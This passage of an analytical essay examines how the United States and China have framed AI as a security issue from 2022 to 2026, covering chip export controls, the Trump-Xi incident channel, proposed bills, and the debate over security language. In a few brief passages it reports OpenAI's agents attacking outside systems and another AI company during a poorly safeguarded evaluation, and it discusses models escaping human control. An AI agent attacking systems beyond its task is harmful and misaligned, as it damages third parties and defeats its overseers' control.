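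Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Political leaders were more interested in what Amodei had said about China. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports both remarks and quotes Chinese experts who thought that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Leavy (2026), by contrast, attacked the essay in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and praised Trump's instincts on the race.

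Other critics questioned Amodei's reasoning or his position. Bauschard argued that Amodei contradicted himself by fearing that advanced AI would escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. Amodei had partly answered this by saying that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and would threaten democracies if they kept control. Bauschard's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that a very large American lead could give Beijing a reason to attack Taiwan or sabotage American projects before the lead became permanent.

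In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but did not want Anthropic, the leading competitor, to set the rules. Anthropic was then preparing to go public and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that kept companies in their current order would benefit the one in the lead.

China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony" in AI, as Stan reports. An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War' tactic* (2026). Liu Shaoshan, a researcher the newspaper interviewed, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic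 infrastructure". This is close to what securitization theory would predict. Global Times had a political reason to collect hostile reactions, so they are not a fair sample of Chinese opinion.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives a less official view in a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Although he worried about what AI would do to his own work and to society, he wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on if he stopped. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He drew the same conclusion about his rivals that many Americans draw about China.

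On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By then the White House had encouraged the whole industry to take steps similar to his first one, and had agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. He proposed a law with five elements, including outside audits and a limit on how quickly companies may use a new model to improve the next one. He still considered stopping altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wanted to keep the export controls.

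This time Anthropic also restrained itself. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, between an eighth and a quarter of the lead Amodei described. It promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomes Amodei's essay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* but thinks it does not go far enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway,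 American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Amodei and Lifland both want an agreement with China but disagree about what should come first. Amodei would widen the American lead and negotiate from strength, though Salib objects that China will not accept permanent second place. Lifland would offer restraint first, which risks some of the lead if China does not reciprocate. Baruch and Gromyko disagreed over the same question of order in 1946.

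## What governments have done since 2022

Under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, the American government has mostly tried to keep its lead in AI, while China has mostly tried to close the gap. Each country has also limited its own AI, but only narrowly.

The table sorts the main actions by outcome and by the threat that officials named: the technology itself, a rival state, or misuse by criminals and terrorists. It is not a full list.

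| Date | Action | Threat named | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China | Rival | Denial |
| Aug 2023 | China's rules for generative AI take effect | Technology, as a source of forbidden content | Self-restraint, narrow |
| Oct 2023 | United States closes gaps in the chip controls | Rival | Denial |
| Oct 2023 | Biden orders developers of the largest models to report to the government | Technology and misuse | Monitoring, no limit |
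| May 2024 | China sets up its third and largest chip fund | Rival | Racing |
| Aug 2024 | European Union's AI Act enters into force | Technology and misuse | Self-restraint |
| Nov 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control of nuclear launch decisions | Technology | Self-restraint, narrow |
| Dec 2024 | United States restricts sales of advanced memory chips; China bans sales of several metals to the United States | Rival | Denial by both |
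| Jan 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order and makes "global AI dominance" official policy | Rival, by implication | Racing |
| July 2025 | American AI Action Plan | Mainly rival | Racing, with some denial |
| Dec 2025 | Trump allows sales of H200 chips to China | Rival | Denial, relaxed |
| Sept 2026 | United States and China set up an AI dialogue and incident channel | Technology | Communication, no limit |
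| Nov 2026 | United States restricts China's use of American chips in other countries | Rival | Denial |
| Nov 2026 | Trump and Xi agree, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military actions | Technology | Self-restraint promised, narrow |
| Dec 2026 | National Security Agency reportedly asks two companies to pause cryptography research | Misuse or rival | Self-restraint requested, narrow |

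When officials named a rival as the threat, they nearly always chose denial or racing. This is almost true by definition for denial, since a government has little reason to withhold chips from a country it does not see as a rival. The rows in which officials named the technology or its misuse are more informative. They include every case of self-restraint, but also two measures that limited nothing. No government in the table capped how powerful a model its own companies could build.

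The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations to assess and reduce the severe risks it poses. European officials justified the law without declaring an emergency or naming an enemy, which makes it a good example of Corry's risk-based approach. But most of the models it covers are American, so Europe gives up less by regulating them than the United States would. In November 2025, after complaints that regulation was making European companies less competitive, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI.

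### The chip controls and China's response

Three weeks before the October 2022 export controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Earlier policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead. In the rule, officials cited China's military planning, its weapons of mass destruction and its surveillance of its own people, but not the danger that an AI system could escape human control.

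The first version restricted a chip only if it was both very fast at calculating and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Fast connections matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 officials dropped the connection test and judged chips by processing power alone, which restricted the new versions too. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limit.

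The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of the chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule. Some took this as proof that the controls had failed, others that the first version had been too loose. DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls therefore seem to have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them.

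The Trump administration has changed direction several times on chip exports to China. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August arranged to receive 15% of the revenue. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 in return for 25%. Taking a share of the sales gives the government a financial interest in a trade that it also describes as a danger. Floyd's test is meant to detect this kind of mismatch between words and actions.

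China responded to American technology controls with restrictions of its own. In 2023 it barred operators of key infrastructure from buying chips made by the American company Micron, and began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024, a day after the United States announced a new round of controls. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and chipmaking tools. It suspended those controls after Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month.

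China also tried to replace the chips it could no longer buy. Its 2024 chip fund has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in 2025 officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200 as China builds its own supply. He thought the Chinese chip industry was probably many years behind.

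This looks like the security dilemma. The controls probably accelerated China's drive for self-sufficiency, as Chan told Congress, but they cannot have started it, because China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls.

### Racing by plan and by budget

The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". The plan proposed more than 90 actions under three headings: faster innovation, more data centres and power stations, and American leadership abroad. It told agencies to look for regulations that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend federal AI money. It also proposed selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software so that they would not buy Chinese ones.

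The administration acknowledged in the plan that people poorly understand how the most advanced models work, and proposed research into interpreting and controlling them. One reason it gave was that the armed forces cannot safely rely on systems that behave unpredictably. The administration thus treated the technology's dangers as a reason to improve it faster, and the plan put no limit on what companies may build. In December 2025 Trump went further and ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

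Military spending is harder to interpret. For the 2026 financial year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time it had given them a separate budget line. That line consists partly of money previously budgeted under other headings, so it does not show how fast spending has grown. In July 2025 the Pentagon also offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. China publishes no comparable figure. CSET, the Georgetown think tank, estimated from 2020 purchasing records that the Chinese armed forces were spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, but that estimate and the Pentagon's budget line cover different things.

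These sums are small beside the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026. The US government has raced mostly by removing obstacles for companies. It has also resisted limits companies set for themselves. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

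### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two meetings, along with tariff cuts and a trade truce until 10 January 2027.

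The AI talks grew out of the trade talks. On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the negotiators left chip controls out. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called the AI discussion at these trade consultations the two countries' first AI dialogue.

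At the White House that week, Xi urged that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two governments then announced that they would continue the dialogue on both AI's benefits and its risks, and open a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

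The American and Chinese governments used different terms for AI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence", or SI, which his administration uses for all AI, not only systems that outperform people. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese government's version uses "AI" throughout. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions side by side. The difference has had no practical effect so far, though it is a bad sign if the two governments disagree about whether they adopted a shared name.

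The more serious gap concerns what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear when the channel should be used and what a notification should contain. Two months later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). American officials might have in mind a model that escapes its developer's control. Chinese officials, for whom *anquan* also covers social stability, might have other incidents in mind. Like the Cold War hotline, the channel could prevent a misunderstanding without limiting either side's technology.

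Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted it to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, but warned against illusions about their differences. In September, China's foreign ministry had welcomed the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

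The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and three accounts of what they said about AI differ:

- Trump told NBC that both men thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).
- Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved", as AsiaOne reports.
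- The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. In it Xi says that the two countries "should" coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

The Chinese text therefore confirms what they discussed but not that they agreed. If Bessent's account is right, the promise is much broader than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but also much vaguer. "Major" could exclude most drone strikes, and a human who approves a list of targets in a few seconds would count as "involved". By late November neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

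The dialogue was due to meet again in November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, but neither Xinhua's account nor the report of his remarks afterwards mentions a separate session. It is therefore unclear whether the officials met a second time or whether the dialogue has decided anything.

### The November chip rule and the problem of cause

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department closed another gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify who is using their chips, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. Sellers also need licences to ship advanced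 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that someone will pass them on.

Officials wrote that they wanted to stop companies based in "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that they issued the 132-page text as an "interim final rule", a form that skips public consultation and is often reserved for emergencies. In securitization theory, issuing a rule this way would be an extraordinary measure, but the Biden administration had issued the 2022 controls in the same form. By 2026 the procedure had become routine, much like the long-established securitizations that Hansen describes.

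The rule seems to be a clear case of fear of a rival leading to denial. Yet several other things had also happened before it:

- The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, since 2024.
- The House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.
- Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.
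- Bessent had publicly criticized the Commerce Department for acting too late.

Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes *The Wall Street Journal*, which called the rule "long-awaited" but also a sign of the Huang affair's influence on policy. Worry about China may explain why officials wanted such a rule, and the scandal may explain why they issued it that week. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, officials delayed the rule to protect relations with China and issued it because of the scandal, while the fear of Chinese AI hardly changed.

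The order of events can rule out a cause. ChatGPT cannot have prompted the October 2022 controls, because OpenAI released it almost eight weeks later. But the order cannot show which of several earlier events caused a later one, or that one event led to another when a third may have led to both. OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems before Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Bessent proposed the incident channel eight days after the essay. The attack could have prompted both men independently.

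Comparing decisions that the same people made at the same time is more informative. In one week of November, the Trump administration restricted China's access to chips and discussed shared safeguards with Xi. The rivalry was equally intense in both cases, so it cannot by itself explain the difference. The named threat was Chinese companies' models in the first case and machines acting without human control in the second. But the effect on the American lead differed too, since selling more chips might reduce it a lot, while promising to keep humans involved reduces it little. The comparison therefore fits the idea that the named threat matters, but it fits equally well with governments cooperating only when they give up little by doing so.

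American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response to the rule, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The summit still went ahead, with both leaders praising their relationship, though the new restrictions may have narrowed what they could discuss.

### Hacking and codebreaking

No federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model with strong hacking abilities, even though hacking by AI is mainly a danger of misuse, which governments might be expected to restrain more easily than a race for power. There was no such law in April 2026 either, when Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking ability. The company, not the government, chose which organizations could use the model to secure their software. The research group Epoch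 AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws.

Much of the official response has been about defence. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, *Newsweek* reported. California instead sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking that summer, according to CyberScoop.

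Bessent, by contrast, said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. The argument has some force, since a defender with a better model can find and repair flaws first. But criminals can also use American models, and a faster race gives everyone less time to make repairs.

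The nearest thing to a government request for self-restraint concerned cryptography research. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they found in encryption. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

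The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it had two reasons to want the work kept quiet. A pause would keep new attacks from criminals and rival states, and it would leave the agency among the few that knew about them. The request therefore combines self-restraint with secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing such research because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause at two American companies would give China or others time to find the same weaknesses.

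### Bills in Congress and declarations abroad

The strongest American proposals for self-restraint are still bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
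| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | One Republican among its backers | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harm their models cause unintentionally, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to the cap missing from the first table. Its liability rule shows that its drafters are worried about the technology as well as who uses it. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time at the current pace of development.

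Trump is the main obstacle to federal regulation. On the day he discussed guardrails with Xi, he said he opposed strong regulations meant to "control and suppress SI" and would not allow them, according to BigGo Finance. Democrats won control of Congress in November's elections, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. States have moved faster. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

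Other governments have issued declarations. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits. Neither the United States nor China signed. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. He named the technology itself as the threat, warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will promote the compact when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are both members, so Britain will at least be able to put the proposal to them.

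## The case for less or narrower security language

Burnham warned of a tipping point, hoping to bring governments together, but denial or racing has often followed such warnings. Some researchers therefore want officials to discuss AI's dangers in calmer terms, or to reserve security language for a few specific dangers. Others distrust emergency politics whatever its purpose.

### Regulating AI like medicines or aircraft

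Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want governments to handle AI through conventional policymaking, without routinely securitizing it. They imagine officials gradually moving from talk of adversaries to talk of risks, with AI eventually becoming an ordinary political subject. They think risk language makes global agreements easier because it lets governments take the dangers seriously without a permanent emergency. They admit that their approach requires trust between rivals, common standards and rules that keep pace with the technology.

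Their examples of such ordinary regulation are medicines and aviation, though they concede that controlling every powerful AI system would probably require securitization first.

The history of medicines suggests that ordinary politics can produce strict control. American regulators decide whether each new drug may go on sale, and Congress gave them this role without naming an enemy. But it did so after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937. The following year, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Legislators may therefore wait for deaths before they act.

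Aviation shows that a regulator can move fast once it has the power. In March 2019 China grounded Boeing's 737 MAX one day after the aircraft's second fatal crash, and the United States did so two days later. Neither country needed a new law. But the two crashes had killed 346 people, and the American regulator had left much of the safety checking to Boeing.

The United States has no comparable system for AI. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that no comprehensive federal regime requires review before release, outside audits or incident reports, and none lets officials stop a deployment. Companies have their own safety frameworks, but these vary, and competitive pressure can weaken them.

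AI can also do harm before anyone sells it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company in the summer of 2026, during a security evaluation that had too few safeguards. Developers then found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A rule that applied only at the point of sale, as drug approval does, would have missed all of them. Regulators would have to supervise the laboratories, which is closer to the extensive control that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells thought would need securitization.

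Unlike an emergency, which can end, risk management may continue indefinitely. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that it can spread a vague, constant unease and make insecurity seem normal.

### Naming specific dangers

Officials could instead keep security language but apply it only to specific capabilities and practices, such as help with biological weapons, the unrestricted release of dangerous models or the use of AI in weapons. They would treat most other AI progress as an economic matter. This would avoid the sweeping national framing that *Against Aschenbrenner* criticized.

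In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a strong model whose weights anyone could download. Much of the alarm in Washington was about a Chinese company catching up, whereas a narrower alarm would have been about the free release of powerful models, whoever made them. OpenAI released o3-mini the same month and rated it a "medium" risk for autonomy, the first of its models to reach that level, but this attracted much less attention.

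Goldsmith's *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* addresses one such danger, arguing that the United States and China both have an interest in preventing freely available models from speeding up work on biological weapons, even while they compete for primacy in AI. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues more broadly that the United States can have a national security interest in AI safety without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. But this approach would exclude a cap on frontier training, the measure that people who fear loss of control want most.

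Narrow limits are hard to enforce when one model has many uses. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers had used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, points out that nobody knows whether the researchers meant to build weapons, although some had evaded access controls and hidden sensitive parts of their work. A vaccine developer might ask a model many of the same questions. If a company blocks the answers, it also blocks useful medical work. If it decides based on who is asking, it has to investigate its users.

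A company that investigates its users may end up sorting them by nationality. Zhang (2026), in *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI*, describes reports that Anthropic had experimented with identifying which users of its coding assistant, Claude Code, were in China. Anthropic was also accusing several Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Zhang writes that disputes over who may use advanced AI had become the latest focus of the US-China rivalry. The case shows how easily a question about access to AI becomes a question about China, although Anthropic was protecting its technology, not expanding a biosecurity rule.

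Freely downloadable models make the problem worse, because their developers cannot see who uses them and users can remove the safeguards. To control one dangerous use, a government would have to restrict the model's release, or even its training, which would restrict every other use as well.

The narrow security restrictions most likely to work are those applied outside the AI model. Someone who designs a virus with AI still needs DNA, and a company that makes DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer whichever model was used. The Belfer Center reports, however, that American rules cover federally funded research but don't bind all private suppliers, and that a buyer could split up a suspicious order. Pandemic preparation, which Tabarrok recommends, helps whether an outbreak is deliberate, accidental or natural. Neither measure requires officials to agree on an enemy. For the risk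 of losing control of AI, there is no similar place to run checks outside the model, except perhaps the data centre.

A narrow warning may also attract attention that a general one does not. War on the Rocks suggests that Washington's light-touch approach to AI may be changing because of one capability, the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos model, though no federal law has resulted yet.

### A pathogen or a missile

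Yang (2026) argues in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that the Cold War hotline is mostly the wrong comparison for the AI incident channel from the September summit between Trump and Xi. Many commentators had used that comparison to judge the summit. A few states own nuclear weapons, keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command, whereas most AI risk is spread much more widely. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February to a majority in September.

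Yang wants an early-warning system instead of a symbolic hotline. He cites several accounts that describe the new channel as only an open line between Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical staff.

The analogy fits the way AI spreads. Matias and Zhang describe a University of Toronto experiment showing that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices. A call between two governments would not stop such a worm. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting to cover open models and AI agents as well as the largest developers.

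But disease surveillance has two weaknesses that AI surveillance would probably share. Public health systems often notice an outbreak only after it has started to spread, as the Belfer Center observes, and software can spread much faster than a virus. Governments also have reasons to hide outbreaks. China withheld information about SARS for months in 2002 and 2003, before international rules required states to report such events within 24 hours of assessing them. An AI company might hide an incident to keep its customers.

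The analogy is also of little help in understanding racing, because companies and governments expect to gain from more capable AI, whereas hardly anyone gains from a more capable pathogen. Surveillance may limit the damage from a dangerous system without slowing work on the next one.

Talk of disease does not guarantee calm politics either. In 2020 governments closed borders and confined people to their homes, and American and Chinese officials blamed each other for the pandemic.

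### Who gains from an emergency

The Copenhagen School prefers desecuritization because it distrusts the powers that an emergency creates. E-International Relations quotes its view of security as "a failure to deal with issues of normal politics". Wæver criticized progressives who accepted that more security is always better and only wanted it to cover more causes, such as the environment. He thought the word would keep its association with defence and the state whatever they applied it to, and that state elites could use the label to take control of the issue. He compared challenging those elites to playing against an opponent who can change the rules at any time. Safety advocates who present AI catastrophe as a security problem put themselves in this position.

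Hobson and Corry doubt that naming humanity as the thing to protect solves this problem. They fear that "a global security elite" would act within existing international hierarchies and extend them. People have often used violence in the name of humanity or civilization while treating some groups as not fully part of it. Talk of a single threatened humanity can also hide that some people create much more of the danger than others and some are much more exposed to it.

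The Non-Proliferation Treaty partly supports critics of security language, since it lets five states keep their nuclear weapons while its other members agree not to acquire them. An AI treaty could likewise reserve the most powerful models for the United States and China. Yet countries without nuclear weapons also benefited from having fewer nuclear-armed neighbours, so an unequal limit may still be better than none.

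Risk language does not necessarily prevent the concentration of power. Hobson and Corry warn that it could spread securitization further than anyone wanted, since almost anything might contribute to a future catastrophe. This is a problem for Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's argument if officials adopt the calm vocabulary of risk but retain secret and exceptional powers.

AI companies may also gain from security language. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that AI executives who warn of catastrophe make themselves look indispensable and draw attention away from present harms such as the surveillance of workers. He calls national security "another trump card against democratic deliberation". The companies do have an interest in these warnings, but that doesn't make the warnings false. He also describes the danger as theoretical, which is harder to defend after the incidents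 of 2026.

Desecuritization can also harm people if the issue is then neglected. Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* cites a study of Sierra Leone after its civil war, where women who had fought did not receive the funding and attention that male fighters did. If governments stopped treating AI as a security matter, they might close the testing centres without creating a civilian regulator to replace them.

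Much of this risk comes from treating AI and China as one problem. Governments could try to stop treating the rivalry with China as a security threat while still treating the technology as dangerous. Reagan and Gorbachev did something similar when they came to fear each other less but still feared nuclear war.

### Can ordinary politics keep up?

People who favour alarm raise the serious objection that AI may not leave time for any of these proposals. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for developers of the largest models did not begin until August 2025. By contrast, the American chip controls of October 2022 took full effect within two weeks. If dangerous capabilities can appear in months, a new generation of models may escape control while a legislature is still debating the previous one.

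They also argue that security language will stay in politics even if careful speakers stop using it, and that only those who want to race would then describe AI as a matter of survival. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes how Washington moved from shared risk management to technological competition within 2025. By December, even the international network of AI safety institutes had dropped "safety" from its name.

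The change in Washington shows that risk language can fail politically, but not that more alarming language would have succeeded. A new president had taken office with different aims, and advocates had already been warning of extinction since 2023. The chip controls were fast because they restricted a rival, and nobody has yet shown that emergency politics can limit a country's own leading companies as quickly. Some quiet cooperation also continued. The same China Focus article reports that American and Chinese researchers met at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare their countries' rules for advanced AI.

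Louder warnings were tested in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, in a post viewed about 170 million times. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) argued that the next step was to make both sceptics and China "properly scared".

Beijing rejected the warnings as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The column says China's leaders worry more that people will use AI to tear society apart, and recommends starting with threats that both countries recognize. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) adds that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Smith could reply that Beijing's skepticism is why China needs convincing, but a Chinese audience has little reason to trust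 a warning from its American competitors. As the game models showed, an alarm that persuades only one government may leave both racing.

### What each side should expect to see

Each position implies something about what governments will do next.

| Position | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI as an ordinary risk | Legislatures pass binding rules without invoking an enemy, and the rules survive a change of government | Rules stay voluntary, or come only after a disaster |
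| Securitize only specific dangers | Rivals adopt similar safeguards, for example on DNA orders, while other AI work continues freely | Controls on one capability spread to whole models or nationalities |
| Avoid emergency politics | Emergency powers outlast their purpose and favour those who hold them; restraint follows lower tension | Governments use emergency powers to limit their own developers, then give the powers up |
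| Raise the alarm | Governments limit their own developers soon after a warning, and rivals follow | Warnings lead mainly to denial and racing |

The MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, could help distinguish these views. If Congress passed it after ordinary safety hearings, that would support the case for risk regulation. If Congress passed it only after a frightening attack, the case for alarm would look stronger, though legislators also needed a disaster before they regulated medicines. If it passed with an exemption for models the government considered vital to competition with China, Wæver would have been right about who controls an issue once it becomes a matter of security.
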